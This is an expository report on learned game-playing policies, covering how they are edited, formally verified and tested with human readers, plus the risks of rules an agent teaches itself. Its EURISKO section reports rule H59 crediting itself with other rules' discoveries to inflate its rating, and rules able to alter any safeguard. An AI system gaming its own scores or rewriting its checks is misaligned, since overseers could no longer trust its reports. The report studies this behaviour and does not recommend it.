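The calculation is the same whoever proposes the edit. In a small trial, Garrido-Merchán gave three of the weaker lists to the language model Claude and asked it to find the fault. Claude found that the clause for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent standing there without the key got stuck. It wrote four new clauses, and the exact check accepted all four. The three lists' returns rose from 0.50, 0.50 and 0.34 to the maximum. The automatic search had needed 65, 98 and 57 calculations to reach the maximum, while Claude's edits needed one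 each. Three lists are too few to show how often a language model would find such a fault.

Few games allow this kind of check. The states have to be few enough to list, and the program needs an exact model of what each action does in each state. With a standard method, ten times as many states require up to a thousand times as much computation, although shortcuts can reduce this. An Atari game has far too many states, and its workings are hidden inside the console's code. For the control tasks, where the measurements vary continuously, Garrido-Merchán went back to replay.

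### Proving that a mistake never happens

Even an exact return is an average, so a serious failure from one rare starting state may barely affect it. Formal verification instead aims to prove that a policy has some property in every state of a given set. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) gives the main reason for using it: tests alone cannot rule out unsafe behaviour under rare conditions. Decision trees suit this approach because each leaf prescribes a single action for a region with simple boundaries.

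The best-known example is the small tree for simplified Pong that Bastani and colleagues corrected by adding one test. The ball bounces off three walls of a court 30 units wide and 20 high, and the agent moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom. The proof that the agent never loses goes like this:

1. Assume that the ball starts somewhere in the upper half of the court. Its vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step.
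2. At a speed of at least 1, the ball needs no more than 40 steps to travel down the court and back up. If it always returns to the upper half within 40 steps, the same argument applies again from there, and so the game never ends.
3. Write the movements of the ball and the paddle, including the tree's choices, as a set of conditions for each of the 40 steps.
4. Have a solver search for a starting state from which the ball does not return. If the solver proves that there is none, the agent never loses.

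This search found the original tree's fault, which made the paddle swing back and forth near the edge of the screen. Making the paddle one unit longer fixed this as well as the extra test did. Each check took less than five seconds, so repeating it after every edit would be practical.

Bastani and colleagues could not prove the same for the Atari version because they had no exact description of how that game works. Instead, they checked the robustness of its 769-node tree, which is how far the inputs can change before the tree outputs a different action. This check uses only the policy, so it doesn't require a description of the game.

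The three-leaf Pong tree from the start of this report is an example. In the opening state, the gap between ball and paddle is 19 pixels, and the agent moves down as long as the gap is more than 10. If the measured heights of the ball and the paddle can each be wrong by up to e pixels, the measured gap can shrink by up to 2e, so the agent still moves down if e is below 4.5.

For a larger tree, a program measures the distance from the state to the nearest point in each leaf that has a different action, and takes the smallest. Bastani and colleagues did this for five states, in under three seconds each, and found distances between 0.5 and 2.8. For a neural network, the specialised tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. A robust action is not necessarily correct, since a tree that always moves up is perfectly robust.

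Verma and colleagues proved a related property of a racing program in the same year. If the engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, the accelerator setting changes by no more than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved limits on how far the program can turn the wheel, but these were much wider than the range the simulator allows, so they had little practical value.

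### Longer proofs and larger systems

Bastani and colleagues also verified a CartPole tree, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics. König and colleagues have since extended such proofs considerably. Their method starts with a box that contains every possible starting state. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree assigns a single action to each piece, and calculates where each piece can end up one step later. It then encloses each result in a new box and repeats.

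If every box stays inside the safe region, the policy is safe for that number of steps. The enclosing boxes are slightly too large, so the method can wrongly flag a safe policy, but it cannot pass an unsafe one.

They applied the method to six CartPole policies with nearly perfect returns. All six passed a ten-step check, but none passed a 200-step check, and the method could verify one of them for only 27 steps. They also checked 21 trees distilled with VIPER and found real failures within 200 steps in 20 of them. The trees varied widely in size and skill, so some of these failures are unsurprising, but one was in the tree that failed from only 12 in 100 million starts.

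König and colleagues then used the failures to improve the policies. They traced each failure back to an earlier state from which the agent might still recover, and started half of the new training games from such states. In CartPole, this raised the average number of steps they could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with about 85 for the same amount of training with ordinary starts. They could not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps, mostly because the computer ran out of memory.

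The results were better in MountainCarContinuous, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. None of the 12 original trees could be relied on to reach the top within 200 steps. After retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car gets there from every starting position, compared with 46 when retraining used ordinary starts.

The guarantees are weaker for larger systems. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied groups of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages. They distilled each drone's network into a decision tree with about 1,800 tests and checked 18 properties with a program that calculates probabilities. The trees satisfied 16 of them, including a 1 percent limit on the chance of a collision. The calculated chance was 0.3 percent.

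The calculation covers the trees and is not a proof about the drones' networks. It relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. It also adds some random errors to each tree's choices, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that this errs on the side of safety. They tested the original networks separately in simulation, where the results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

A proof is also useful only if someone checks the right property. Kohler and colleagues give an example in which a solver can check whether the policy ever fires an engine that pushes a spacecraft downwards when it is close to the ground. Proving that this never happens doesn't show that the spacecraft won't tip over. They say that writing questions that cover every risk is an unsolved problem.

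### When a good edit lowers the score

In the CartPole experiments, the average return fell from 496 to 423 as the provably safe period grew. König and colleagues think the likely reason is that their training games stopped after 200 steps, while the return counted up to 500 steps. A test based on return alone would have rejected many of these changes, including some that would suit a user who cares most about the first 90 steps.

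The conflict is worse when the reward is misspecified, because the edit may be meant to lower the score. The rule that sends the Seaquest submarine to the surface with its divers gives up points from shooting. If the total score falls, Garrido-Merchán's loop would discard the rule, and a replay that compares only returns would count it as a failure. The exact calculation would not help, because it would still measure the misspecified reward.

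Before the replay, the tester has to choose a measure that matches the edit's purpose, such as divers rescued or levels completed. One measure is rarely enough. The success rate of the Seaquest edit counts cases where at least one diver reaches the surface, so it does not show whether the agent ever rescues a full group of six. Counting full groups and measuring survival time as well would show this.

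Some requirements for an edited policy are better treated as limits than as goals. For example, a new rule for rescuing divers should not make the submarine run out of oxygen more often, however many divers it saves. Such limits can be checked separately from the score. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) defined safety properties for several Atari games and checked whether trained agents satisfied them. The best agents available at the time reliably satisfied only a few of the properties, and every agent violated some of the critical ones. Giacobbe and Kroening then added a shield, which uses the game emulator to look a limited number of steps ahead and block unsafe actions.

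The score is still worth recording because a large, unexpected drop may indicate a mistake in the edit. In Seaquest, part of any drop could come from not firing on the way up, but the agent can fire and still rescue divers. Returning `UPFIRE` instead of `UP` might recover some of the lost points without losing any rescues, and another replay on the same seeds would show whether it does.

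## What people manage to do with learned rules in experiments

A computer can replay an edited policy or prove that it never makes a certain mistake, but a person still has to read the rules and decide what to change. Testing how well people do this is slow and expensive, so researchers often estimate readability by computer instead. Most of the experiments that did test people used small groups, and the results are mixed.

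### Measuring readability without people

The simplest measure is the number of leaves in a tree. It works reasonably well for comparing two trees that test the same features, but it ignores their shape. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves reaches any action after ten tests, while a single long chain with the same number of leaves needs 1,023 tests to reach some actions. Leaf counts also can't be used to compare a tree with a network, because a network has no leaves.

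In 2025, Kohler and colleagues proposed two measures that work for many kinds of policy. They used the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the entire policy.

Both figures depend on programming details. Neural networks usually run on optimised code that does many multiplications at once, so a large network may take barely longer to run than a small one. Kohler and colleagues therefore translate every policy into plain Python that spells out each operation, and run all the programs on the same type of processor. Without this step, policies of the same type received nearly the same score regardless of size.

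One of their translated policies is for MountainCar, where the car has to escape from a valley. It calculates a score for each action and takes the highest:

```python
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
```

When the car is at −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, and moving right at 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the engine pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, and the engine pushes left. Around the bottom of the valley, the program roughly pushes the car the way it is already going, which is a sensible way to build speed. The program is short and fast, so it does well on both measures, but neither tests whether a reader would find this idea in the nine numbers.

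Kohler and colleagues applied the measures to about 40,000 policies distilled from trained networks. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by running time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size. The type of policy with the best balance of readability and score varied by game. It was a tree on Pong and a small network on LunarLander.

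They support the measures by noting that the results agree with earlier user studies, several of which concerned classification models, but they did not ask people to read the policies they had measured. The measures clearly omit the meaning of the features. Renaming `ball.y` to `f1` throughout a program would barely change its running time and would make it smaller, so it would count as slightly more readable, although a person would find it harder to follow. Loops are also hard to measure, because the spelled-out program gets longer each time a loop repeats, so its size can change during the game.

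In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2024), Bashir, Bowling and Lelis proposed judging a program's interpretability with a language model, which can take names and overall meaning into account. In a rebuilding test, one model describes the program in ordinary language, and another writes a new program from the description alone. If the new program behaves like the original, the description probably contains everything important.

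But a model can fill gaps in the description with its own knowledge. Suppose a Pong program follows the opponent's paddle, and the first model wrongly writes that it follows the ball. The second model then writes a program that does follow the ball. The two programs behave almost identically in the normal game, so the original would get a high score for readability even though the description missed its main fault. A language model may also easily handle a list of 300 clauses that few people would finish reading. Kohler and colleagues object on more practical grounds that querying language models is too inefficient for large comparisons.

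### Working out actions by hand

The most direct test of simulatability is to give people a policy and a game state and ask what the agent will do. Silva and colleagues did this with 15 people and three policies for CartPole: a decision tree, an ordered list of rules and a neural network. They took the tree and the list from their own training runs, but simplified the network to make the arithmetic less frustrating, removing the usual nonlinear steps and reducing each weight to one of two values.

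For each of the three policies, participants worked out the action in five states and then rated how understandable and usable the policy was. They rated the tree and the list higher than the network and finished sooner with them (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the policies were equivalent, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Afterwards, participants saw the full network and consistently said they would have given up on it.

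The published results cover ratings and times but not how many predictions were correct, so a participant who traced the tree quickly but got the wrong answer would count in the tree's favour. The task also did not require anyone to read the whole policy. Even so, 15 people were enough to show a large difference in effort, because each person served as their own comparison and the simplified network was easier to use than a real one.

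### Ratings after a quick look

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to compare a Pong program from INTERPRETER, their distillation method, with three other policies for the game: a set of weighted clauses from NUDGE, a set of rules from SCoBots, and a policy from INSIGHT. The INSIGHT policy calculates four quantities from long polynomials in the positions from the last four frames, then combines them into a score for each action.

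Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on four questions: whether they could tell how much each feature mattered, could follow how the policy used it, trusted the policy to choose the right action for the right reasons, and could easily correct the policy. INTERPRETER's program got the highest ratings, with NUDGE second.

The form told participants they did not have to read the policies carefully, as long as they understood the principle of each. A quick look is probably enough to see that a page of polynomials is hard to follow, but not to judge whether a program acts for the right reasons, which was one of the questions. Ratings also cannot show whether participants would have noticed a program testing the opponent's height instead of the ball's.

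The participants were also experts whom the researchers had contacted directly, and the form asked for their names, which may have led them to rate more generously. Experts are a reasonable group to ask if the readers will be programmers at a game studio, but Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may not apply to people outside machine learning.

### When correct rules make people play worse

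Donald Michie, who had called Quinlan's chess tree a blackout, also set a stricter standard for machine-learned rules, requiring that people who study them get measurably better at the task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, using rules a program had learned for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe).

Ai and colleagues found no consistent effect of the rules in their first three trials, with university students, pupils at a German middle school and online workers. They suggest that the adults already knew noughts and crosses too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the children. They therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same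 resource. Each island or resource corresponds to one of the eight winning lines in the original game, but the lines are not visible on the board.

The learned rules cover positions that the first player can win in one, two or three moves. They rely on the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks on a line whose third cell is empty. In plain English, they are:

1. To win in one move, complete a line.
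2. To win in two, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
3. To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. After your opponent blocks it, use the second rule.

All participants answered 15 questions, practised on nine positions and then answered 15 rotated or mirrored versions of the original questions. During practice, everyone saw the correct moves. Half of the main group also saw explanations, which Ai and colleagues had translated from the learned rules into text and pictures.

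The "cognitive window" is their account of which explanations should help. It sets two limits. One concerns the effort of learning the rules, which they model as a search through every set of rules that the learner could build from the available parts. The number of possible sets is

$$B = m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

where n is the number of clauses, m is the number of templates that a clause can follow, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. For the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 sets, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion. If the rules exceed what a group of people can handle, the explanation should do harm, because people learn only part of it.

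The other limit is the effort of using the rules. Ai and colleagues count the symbols that a person has to keep track of while applying a rule. Making one legal move requires 34 by their count, mostly because the nine cells of the board appear three times in the calculation. A rule can help only if applying it takes less effort than solving the position from the basic rules of the game. The rule for winning in one move doesn't reduce the effort, because looking for a winning move is already the direct solution. The rule for winning in two moves does, because the player counts pairs instead of looking ahead at the opponent's replies.

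The main group was 90 online workers. The analysis included only the 58 whose initial scores were near the average, 29 with explanations and 29 without. The table compares the theory with the results.

| Moves needed to win | Short enough to learn | Saves effort | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No improvement |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Better than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
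| 3 | No | Yes | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

The pattern fits the theory, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on rule length from the same experiment, using participants' written descriptions of their strategies, instead of fixing it in advance. The online workers seemed to manage about two clauses and a group of students about four, while the complete rule for three moves has seven. A convincing test would use these limits to predict the results for a new game.

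The evidence for harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence for benefit. Because the study tested three kinds of position, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets that threshold. The analysis of the students included just nine people, seven with explanations and two without, and found no significant effect.

Few people could restate the rules. Online workers who had seen explanations wrote 37 descriptions for two-move positions, and two of these met the standard for a good answer, compared with one of 33 in the other group. Nobody described the three-move strategy well. Someone who cannot state what a rule does will struggle to predict the effect of editing it.

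### Editing a teammate in Overcooked

In the cooking game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) first tried playing with an existing network-based agent. When the human player passed ingredients across a counter in the middle of the kitchen, the agent stood still for about 80 percent of the remaining game and the team scored 0. When the person worked separately instead, as the agent did, the team scored 40. People might be able to teach such an agent to use the counter if they could edit its rules.

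The experiment tested this idea with 50 people aged 18 to 32, mostly engineering students. Each person played four games in each of two kitchens and tried to score as high as possible in the fourth. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass each other items. In Optional Collaboration, they can work alone, but a soup with mixed ingredients earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns only 30. Both players moved at the same time, so the computer had no speed advantage.

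Paleja and colleagues randomly assigned ten people to each of five conditions:

| Condition | Teammate | Between games |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Tree | The participant edited the tree |
| Retrain | Tree | The computer retrained the tree for five minutes and showed it to the participant |
| View | Tree | The participant looked at the unchanged tree |
| Hidden | Tree | The participant saw only a pause screen |
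| Network | Neural network | The participant saw only a pause screen |

Paleja and colleagues trained the trees by reinforcement learning with gradual tests, much like Silva and colleagues' soft trees. Each tree started with 256 leaves. After redundant branches and branches that no state could reach were removed, the tree for Forced Coordination had two leaves and the one for Optional Collaboration had three. These trees were easy to read but very simple, since a two-leaf tree contains a single yes-or-no test. Each leaf holds a probability for each action, such as fetching an onion or serving a soup, and the agent picks an action at random using those probabilities, so even someone who understood the tree perfectly could not always predict the agent's next action. Paleja and colleagues had tried leaves with one fixed action, but those trees did not learn to play as well.

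In the editor, participants could add or remove tests, choose from 13 yes-or-no features, and change the actions in each leaf or their probabilities. Many of the features were easily recognizable facts about the kitchen, such as what each player was holding and whether a pot was ready. The tree could have up to 16 leaves, and participants had no time limit.

The tree teammates started well behind the network. The table shows their average scores over 50 games with the simulated partners from their training.

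| Kitchen | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 ± 15 | 403 ± 16 |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 ± 19 | 295 ± 2 |

The tree earned 78 percent of the network's score in one kitchen and 58 percent in the other. The network had also trained with 96 agents of varying skill, through a method called Fictitious Co-Play, while the tree had trained with a single partner. A difference between the Network group and the others could therefore come from the training or the starting skill rather than from readability. Comparing View with Hidden is fairer, because both groups had the same teammate and differed only in whether people could see the tree. Comparing Edit with View similarly isolates the effect of editing.

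Seeing the tree did not measurably help participants in either kitchen. But each group had only ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. With groups that small, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. A tree with two or three leaves also contains little information, and participants may have learned as much from watching their teammate play.

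In Optional Collaboration, the Edit group scored significantly higher than the View group in the final game. The Edit and Retrain groups both improved significantly between the first and fourth games (p < 0.01 for each). Some of the improvement from editing may therefore be possible without human input, although the Retrain group's best scores remained significantly below the Network group's.

In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly over the four games. The Edit group's scores dropped after the first game and recovered by the last. Paleja and colleagues compare this to the difficult early period that human teams often go through. Four games are too few to tell whether the scores would have kept rising.

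The network teammate did at least as well as the edited trees in both kitchens. In Forced Coordination, the Network group's best scores were significantly higher than those of the Edit group (p < 0.001), the Retrain and View groups (p < 0.01 for both) and the Hidden group (p < 0.05). Still, several people in the Edit group beat the Network group's highest score in the third and fourth games. In Optional Collaboration, the Network group significantly outscored the three groups that could not edit (p < 0.001 for each), but its lead over the Edit group was not significant. Editing seems to have closed some of the large initial gap, though this result does not show that the two groups were equal.

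In Optional Collaboration, people who were more familiar with decision trees improved more with the editor (p < 0.01). The average usability score was 58, with a standard deviation of 28. Paleja and colleagues count scores above 75 as good and below 35 as poor. Some engineering students found the editor hard to use, and most players would probably find it even harder.

In Optional Collaboration, participants who edited their teammate rated the teamwork as more fluent than people in the Retrain and Hidden groups did (p < 0.01 for both). Their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the Network group.

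In Optional Collaboration, two programmed cooks following a simple hand-written strategy shared ingredients to make mixed soups and earned 408 points. Two programmed cooks who worked separately earned 306, and no group of human participants came near 408. The program controlled both cooks, so the 408 points show what is possible in that kitchen, but not how well a person would do with one hand-written teammate. The result does suggest that training failed to find a fairly obvious strategy. Paleja and colleagues had expected people to supply such strategies through the editor, but the scores indicate that most did not manage this in four games.

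### A readable teammate that starts out stronger

The large gap between trees and networks may be due to how Paleja and colleagues trained their trees. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the tree instead. Their method, Co-π-tree, produces two trees. One predicts what the partner will do next, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. For example, if a soup is ready and the first tree predicts that the partner will deliver it, the second tree can send the agent to fetch onions for the next soup.

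The language model writes the trees and translates them into Python. The program then plays with a partner. The model receives a record of the game, identifies a branch that caused a problem and revises it. The system keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the best one so far. The finished tree plays without the language model.

Co-π-tree played both roles in five kitchens with simulated partners. It outscored every other method in eight of these ten cases, and it beat a network trained by Fictitious Co-Play in all ten. Its relative lead over that network was largest in the Counter Circuit kitchen, where it scored 118 points against 43 in one role and 116 against 38 in the other. Paleja and colleagues trained their network by the same method but used different kitchens and scoring rules, so the results are not directly comparable. The Co-π-tree results still show that a readable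 teammate does not have to start out weaker than a network.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Co-π-tree with human partners, but compared it only with two simplified versions of itself. The first predicted the partner's behaviour while the language model was writing the tree but did not use the prediction during play, and the second made no predictions. The full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens, and most of the differences were significant. But with simulated partners, the first simplified version did better than the full one in six of ten cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that relying on a prediction is less useful when the partner's behaviour is hard to predict.

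Zhang and colleagues argue that people can easily inspect and revise the tree's branches, but in the experiment the language model made all the revisions. The human partners only played alongside the finished version, and the reported results are team scores. The experiment therefore shows that a readable policy can work well with people, but not whether people can improve it.

### From small trees to full-sized policies

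Trees with two or three leaves are much smaller than most of the policies researchers call readable. INTERPRETER's Atari programs have up to 32 leaves, and Gallego's Craftax policy has 149 rules. It is hard to predict how Paleja and colleagues' results would change at these sizes. A larger tree contains more that a player could not guess from watching, so seeing it might help more. But it would also take longer to understand and would probably be harder to edit. The Island Game suggests that even seven clauses can be too many for people with little time to learn them.

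Time also affects what people can do with learned rules. Participants in the Overcooked study spent about 71 minutes on the whole experiment, including eight games and several questionnaires. A developer who works on a game for months could learn a much larger policy and test each edit in hundreds of simulated games before playing with the edited agent. The study's editor offered no such simulation, and Paleja and colleagues suggest adding one.

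None of these experiments asked people to find a rule that works for the wrong reason. Silva and colleagues' participants traced individual actions, the practitioners gave ratings, the Island Game players tried to learn a strategy, and the Overcooked players tried to improve their team's score. The people who played the HackAtari variations had no rules to read. The researchers who found and fixed the faults in Pong and Seaquest had built the methods themselves, and earlier work had already described both faults.

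A direct test could use the Pong program that follows the opponent's paddle. Some participants would get the program, and others an importance map or a video of the agent playing. The researchers would count how many people in each group noticed the fault and how often they called a sound program faulty. Participants with the program would then edit it, and a match against the frozen opponent would show whether the repair worked. Repeating this with programs of 8, 32 and 128 leaves would show how quickly people get worse at finding faults as policies grow.

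## The risks of relying on rules an agent taught itself

In 1981, a computer program won a national war-game tournament with a fleet based on design rules it had learned for itself. Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program found its rules and how he checked them. Some rules were worthless, and one raised its own rating, but others that looked absurd to experienced players led to wins.

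### How EURISKO designed its fleets

In the fleet contest of the game Traveller, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on warships. A ship has about 50 parameters, such as its armour and engines, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so nobody can try every design. Lenat wrote 146 concepts from the game into EURISKO by hand and gave it a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program then worked like this:

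1. It changed the design of a fleet and simulated a battle.
2. It compared the two sides and wrote several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner's design.
3. It checked these rules against records of earlier battles.
4. If several rules passed, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated more battles.
5. It used the successful rules to choose the next changes.

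The program ran overnight. After every 12 hours or so of computing, Lenat read through the results, deleted rules he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked.

### How much the program contributed

Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and the program 40 percent, and added that neither could have won alone. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that draws on an interview with Lenat, repeats this split. The split is Lenat's own estimate, and one could argue that either he or the program deserves more credit.

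The program may deserve more credit. According to Lenat, it came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. His starting fleet resembled those of most other entrants, so the unusual features must have come later. Nobody on the project had played the game before the tournament.

But Lenat also chose the concepts, and his daily selection steered the search even when he proposed no designs himself. A run without his corrections would help settle the question and show how much his checking improved the rules, but he does not report one. He suggests that EURISKO would eventually have corrected the flawed rules itself after wasting a great deal of time. If so, his checks mainly saved computing time.

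### A rule that raised its own rating

EURISKO gave each rule a rating, called its worth, of up to 1,000. In a separate project, where the program looked for better rules of discovery, a new rule called H59 quickly reached 999. Lenat examined the rule but could not see why it was rated so highly until he monitored it as it ran. Whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so got credit for other rules' work.

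This was hard to prevent, because the rules could change any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the program into code that the rules could not modify. He does not say how well this worked.

Another faulty rule classed all machine-written rules as terrible and instructed EURISKO to delete them. The rule was itself machine-written, and by luck it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted when following it.

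### Rules that looked absurd and won

Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The table shows how a typical battle went.

| After round | EURISKO's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

EURISKO's fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that almost no weapon could hit. EURISKO had added it after a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round. In the final, Lenat pointed out that this ship could hold the front line while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

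Other learned rules exploited technicalities in the game's rules. A hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew after the first hit reduced the number to 100.

Experienced players jeered at the fleet. If they had checked the rules each morning instead of Lenat, they might well have deleted the winning rules. Lenat had no experience of the game to mislead him, but he too rewarded rules partly because he understood them. A strange rule therefore needs a test before anyone removes it.

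The rules won the tournament, but that did not make them good naval strategy. Lenat describes many of them as loopholes in an unrealistic simulation. For 1982, the organisers banned repairs and made other changes, which made many of the learned rules useless. A more general rule, to choose designs that are nearly but not quite extreme, still applied. EURISKO won again, this time mostly with fast, unarmoured ships. According to Johnson, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time.

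### A waiting rule that needed a second reader

Language models that write and revise code policies can also keep a bad rule through several revisions. Qiu and colleagues describe a case from NS-Shaft, a game in which the player has to keep dropping to lower platforms. The task was to survive for 15 seconds. The model's fourth program still contained a rule that amounts to this:

```python
if platform_directly_below(player):
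    return "WAIT"      # expects to fall onto it
```

Waiting makes sense when the player is in mid-air, but if it is already standing on a platform, waiting only keeps it there. A second copy of the model, which had been writing its own program for the task, reviewed the code and pointed this out. The next program dropped the rule and had the player walk to the edge instead.

| Program | Main change | Longest survival (seconds) |
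|---|---|---|
| 4 | Still had the waiting rule | 6.8 |
| 5 | Walked off the platform | 12.0 |
| 6 | Changed how it read the screen and steered | 2.5 |
| 7 | Stopped swerving back and forth near hazards | 18.3 |
| 8 | Final adjustment | 14.0 |

Correcting the rule added about five seconds, but the next revision lost more than that. The task also needed another repair, unrelated to waiting. Each program played for at most a minute, so luck may explain some of the differences.

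Qiu and colleagues chose this case because they could trace the effect of the review, so it does not show how often reviews help. In a similar case from Snake, a model's first four programs collected 0, 0, 2 and 1 apples. It then reviewed another copy's program, adopted its method and collected 6, 6, 4 and 6. The drop to 4 came from an attempted improvement, which the model then undid.

Review can expose a persistent error, though on average, as the earlier comparison showed, the same budget achieved more when the models worked separately.

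### Revisions that make a policy worse

The NS-Shaft setbacks are typical of code policies. In the Atari experiments of Ahmed and colleagues, most revised programs scored below the best earlier one, and 28 percent of games scored more than a quarter lower than the game just before. The procedure may contribute to this, because the model always revises its latest program and so can build on a bad change even when an earlier program was better.

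Keeping the best program, as Ahmed and colleagues do, is an easy and clearly useful safeguard, but identifying that program requires a reliable score. Qiu and colleagues never showed their models the official scores, but used them afterwards to pick the best program from each run. A user who took the last NS-Shaft program would have one that missed the goal, although the program before it had succeeded.

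Even a good program can stop working when the game changes. Ahmed and colleagues found that their Flappy Bird programs still survived the full test, without revision, under stronger gravity, added drag or narrower gaps. When gravity pulled upwards, however, even refitting all the numbers in the program did not restore successful play, so the rules themselves would have had to change.

### Agents that settle for a strategy too early

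*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents learn from repeated attempts at unfamiliar games. The researchers designed 20 text games with hidden rules, some contrary to common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work does not. The agents played each game five or ten times. Their neural networks did not change between attempts, so any learning had to come from what the agents stored, such as full records, written lessons or strategy rules.

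Li and colleagues also had between 21 and 30 college students play each game, then compared the three highest scorers with agents built on Claude Opus 5. To see how much players repeated themselves, they measured the similarity of the actions in consecutive attempts:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}$$

Here |a| and |b| are the numbers of actions in the two attempts, and M is the number of actions in matching stretches. If two attempts of ten actions have six in common, the similarity is 12/20, or 0.6. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, the average similarity was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33 percent), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22 percent).

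This suggests that agents stick to what has worked more than people do, but the comparison is biased in the people's favour. Li and colleagues selected the people for their high scores, which makes new personal bests more likely, and did not select the agents in the same way. One of the six kinds of agent also kept nothing between attempts, so its repetition cannot come from stored rules. The difference after setbacks is weak evidence, because chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten even if the observations were independent.

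Records of individual games show how a stored rule can hold an agent back. In GemForge, players combine ingredients and gems to make more valuable gems, and the best possible score is 791. One agent tried to combine jade with opal and failed. Its written instructions then included a rule never to combine gems of the two higher grades, which ruled out combinations it had never tried, including one that works. Its five scores were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. Another agent reached a similar conclusion after a failure and kept repeating a plan that scored 426.

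One failure is very little evidence for a ban on trying combinations. Suppose one combination in five works. An agent that tries one at random has an 80 percent chance of failing, and even after five independent tries it has a 33 percent chance of having found none that work. Once the agent adopts the ban, it stops trying combinations, so it no longer collects evidence that could overturn the ban.

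Stored rules can also record what worked without recording why. In Poisoner, the player learns a king's tastes from the dishes he accepts. One agent kept serving the first dish on the menu, even though the menus changed and the king sometimes refused it. The DoorKey rules that depended on coordinates had much the same problem.

One safeguard is to keep the full record of play instead of a summary, so that the agent can reconsider its conclusions. The table shows the average best score with different kinds of memory, on a scale where 100 is the reference score for each game. Reflexion stores written lessons after each attempt. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a small program that tracks the state of the game.

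| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 53.4 | 48.7 |
| Full record | 63.3 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Lessons (Reflexion) | 61.6 | 64.8 | 53.5 |
| Instructions and program (EvoTest) | 62.4 | 66.1 | 47.5 |

Full records worked slightly better with Kimi K3, but written lessons or instructions worked better with Opus 5, so abandoning rules is not a general solution. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the attempts that support it, so that the agent can return to the evidence when something unexpected happens, but they have not tested this. EURISKO used a related safeguard. When it wrote rules that were probably too broad, it followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. An agent that did the same would still occasionally test a doubtful ban on combining gems.

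### Names that do not match what a concept measures

A readable rule can mislead if a concept in it doesn't measure what its name suggests. This can happen when a neural network learns the concepts while training only on the final answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives correct answers that obey its rules but attaches the wrong meanings to the concepts.

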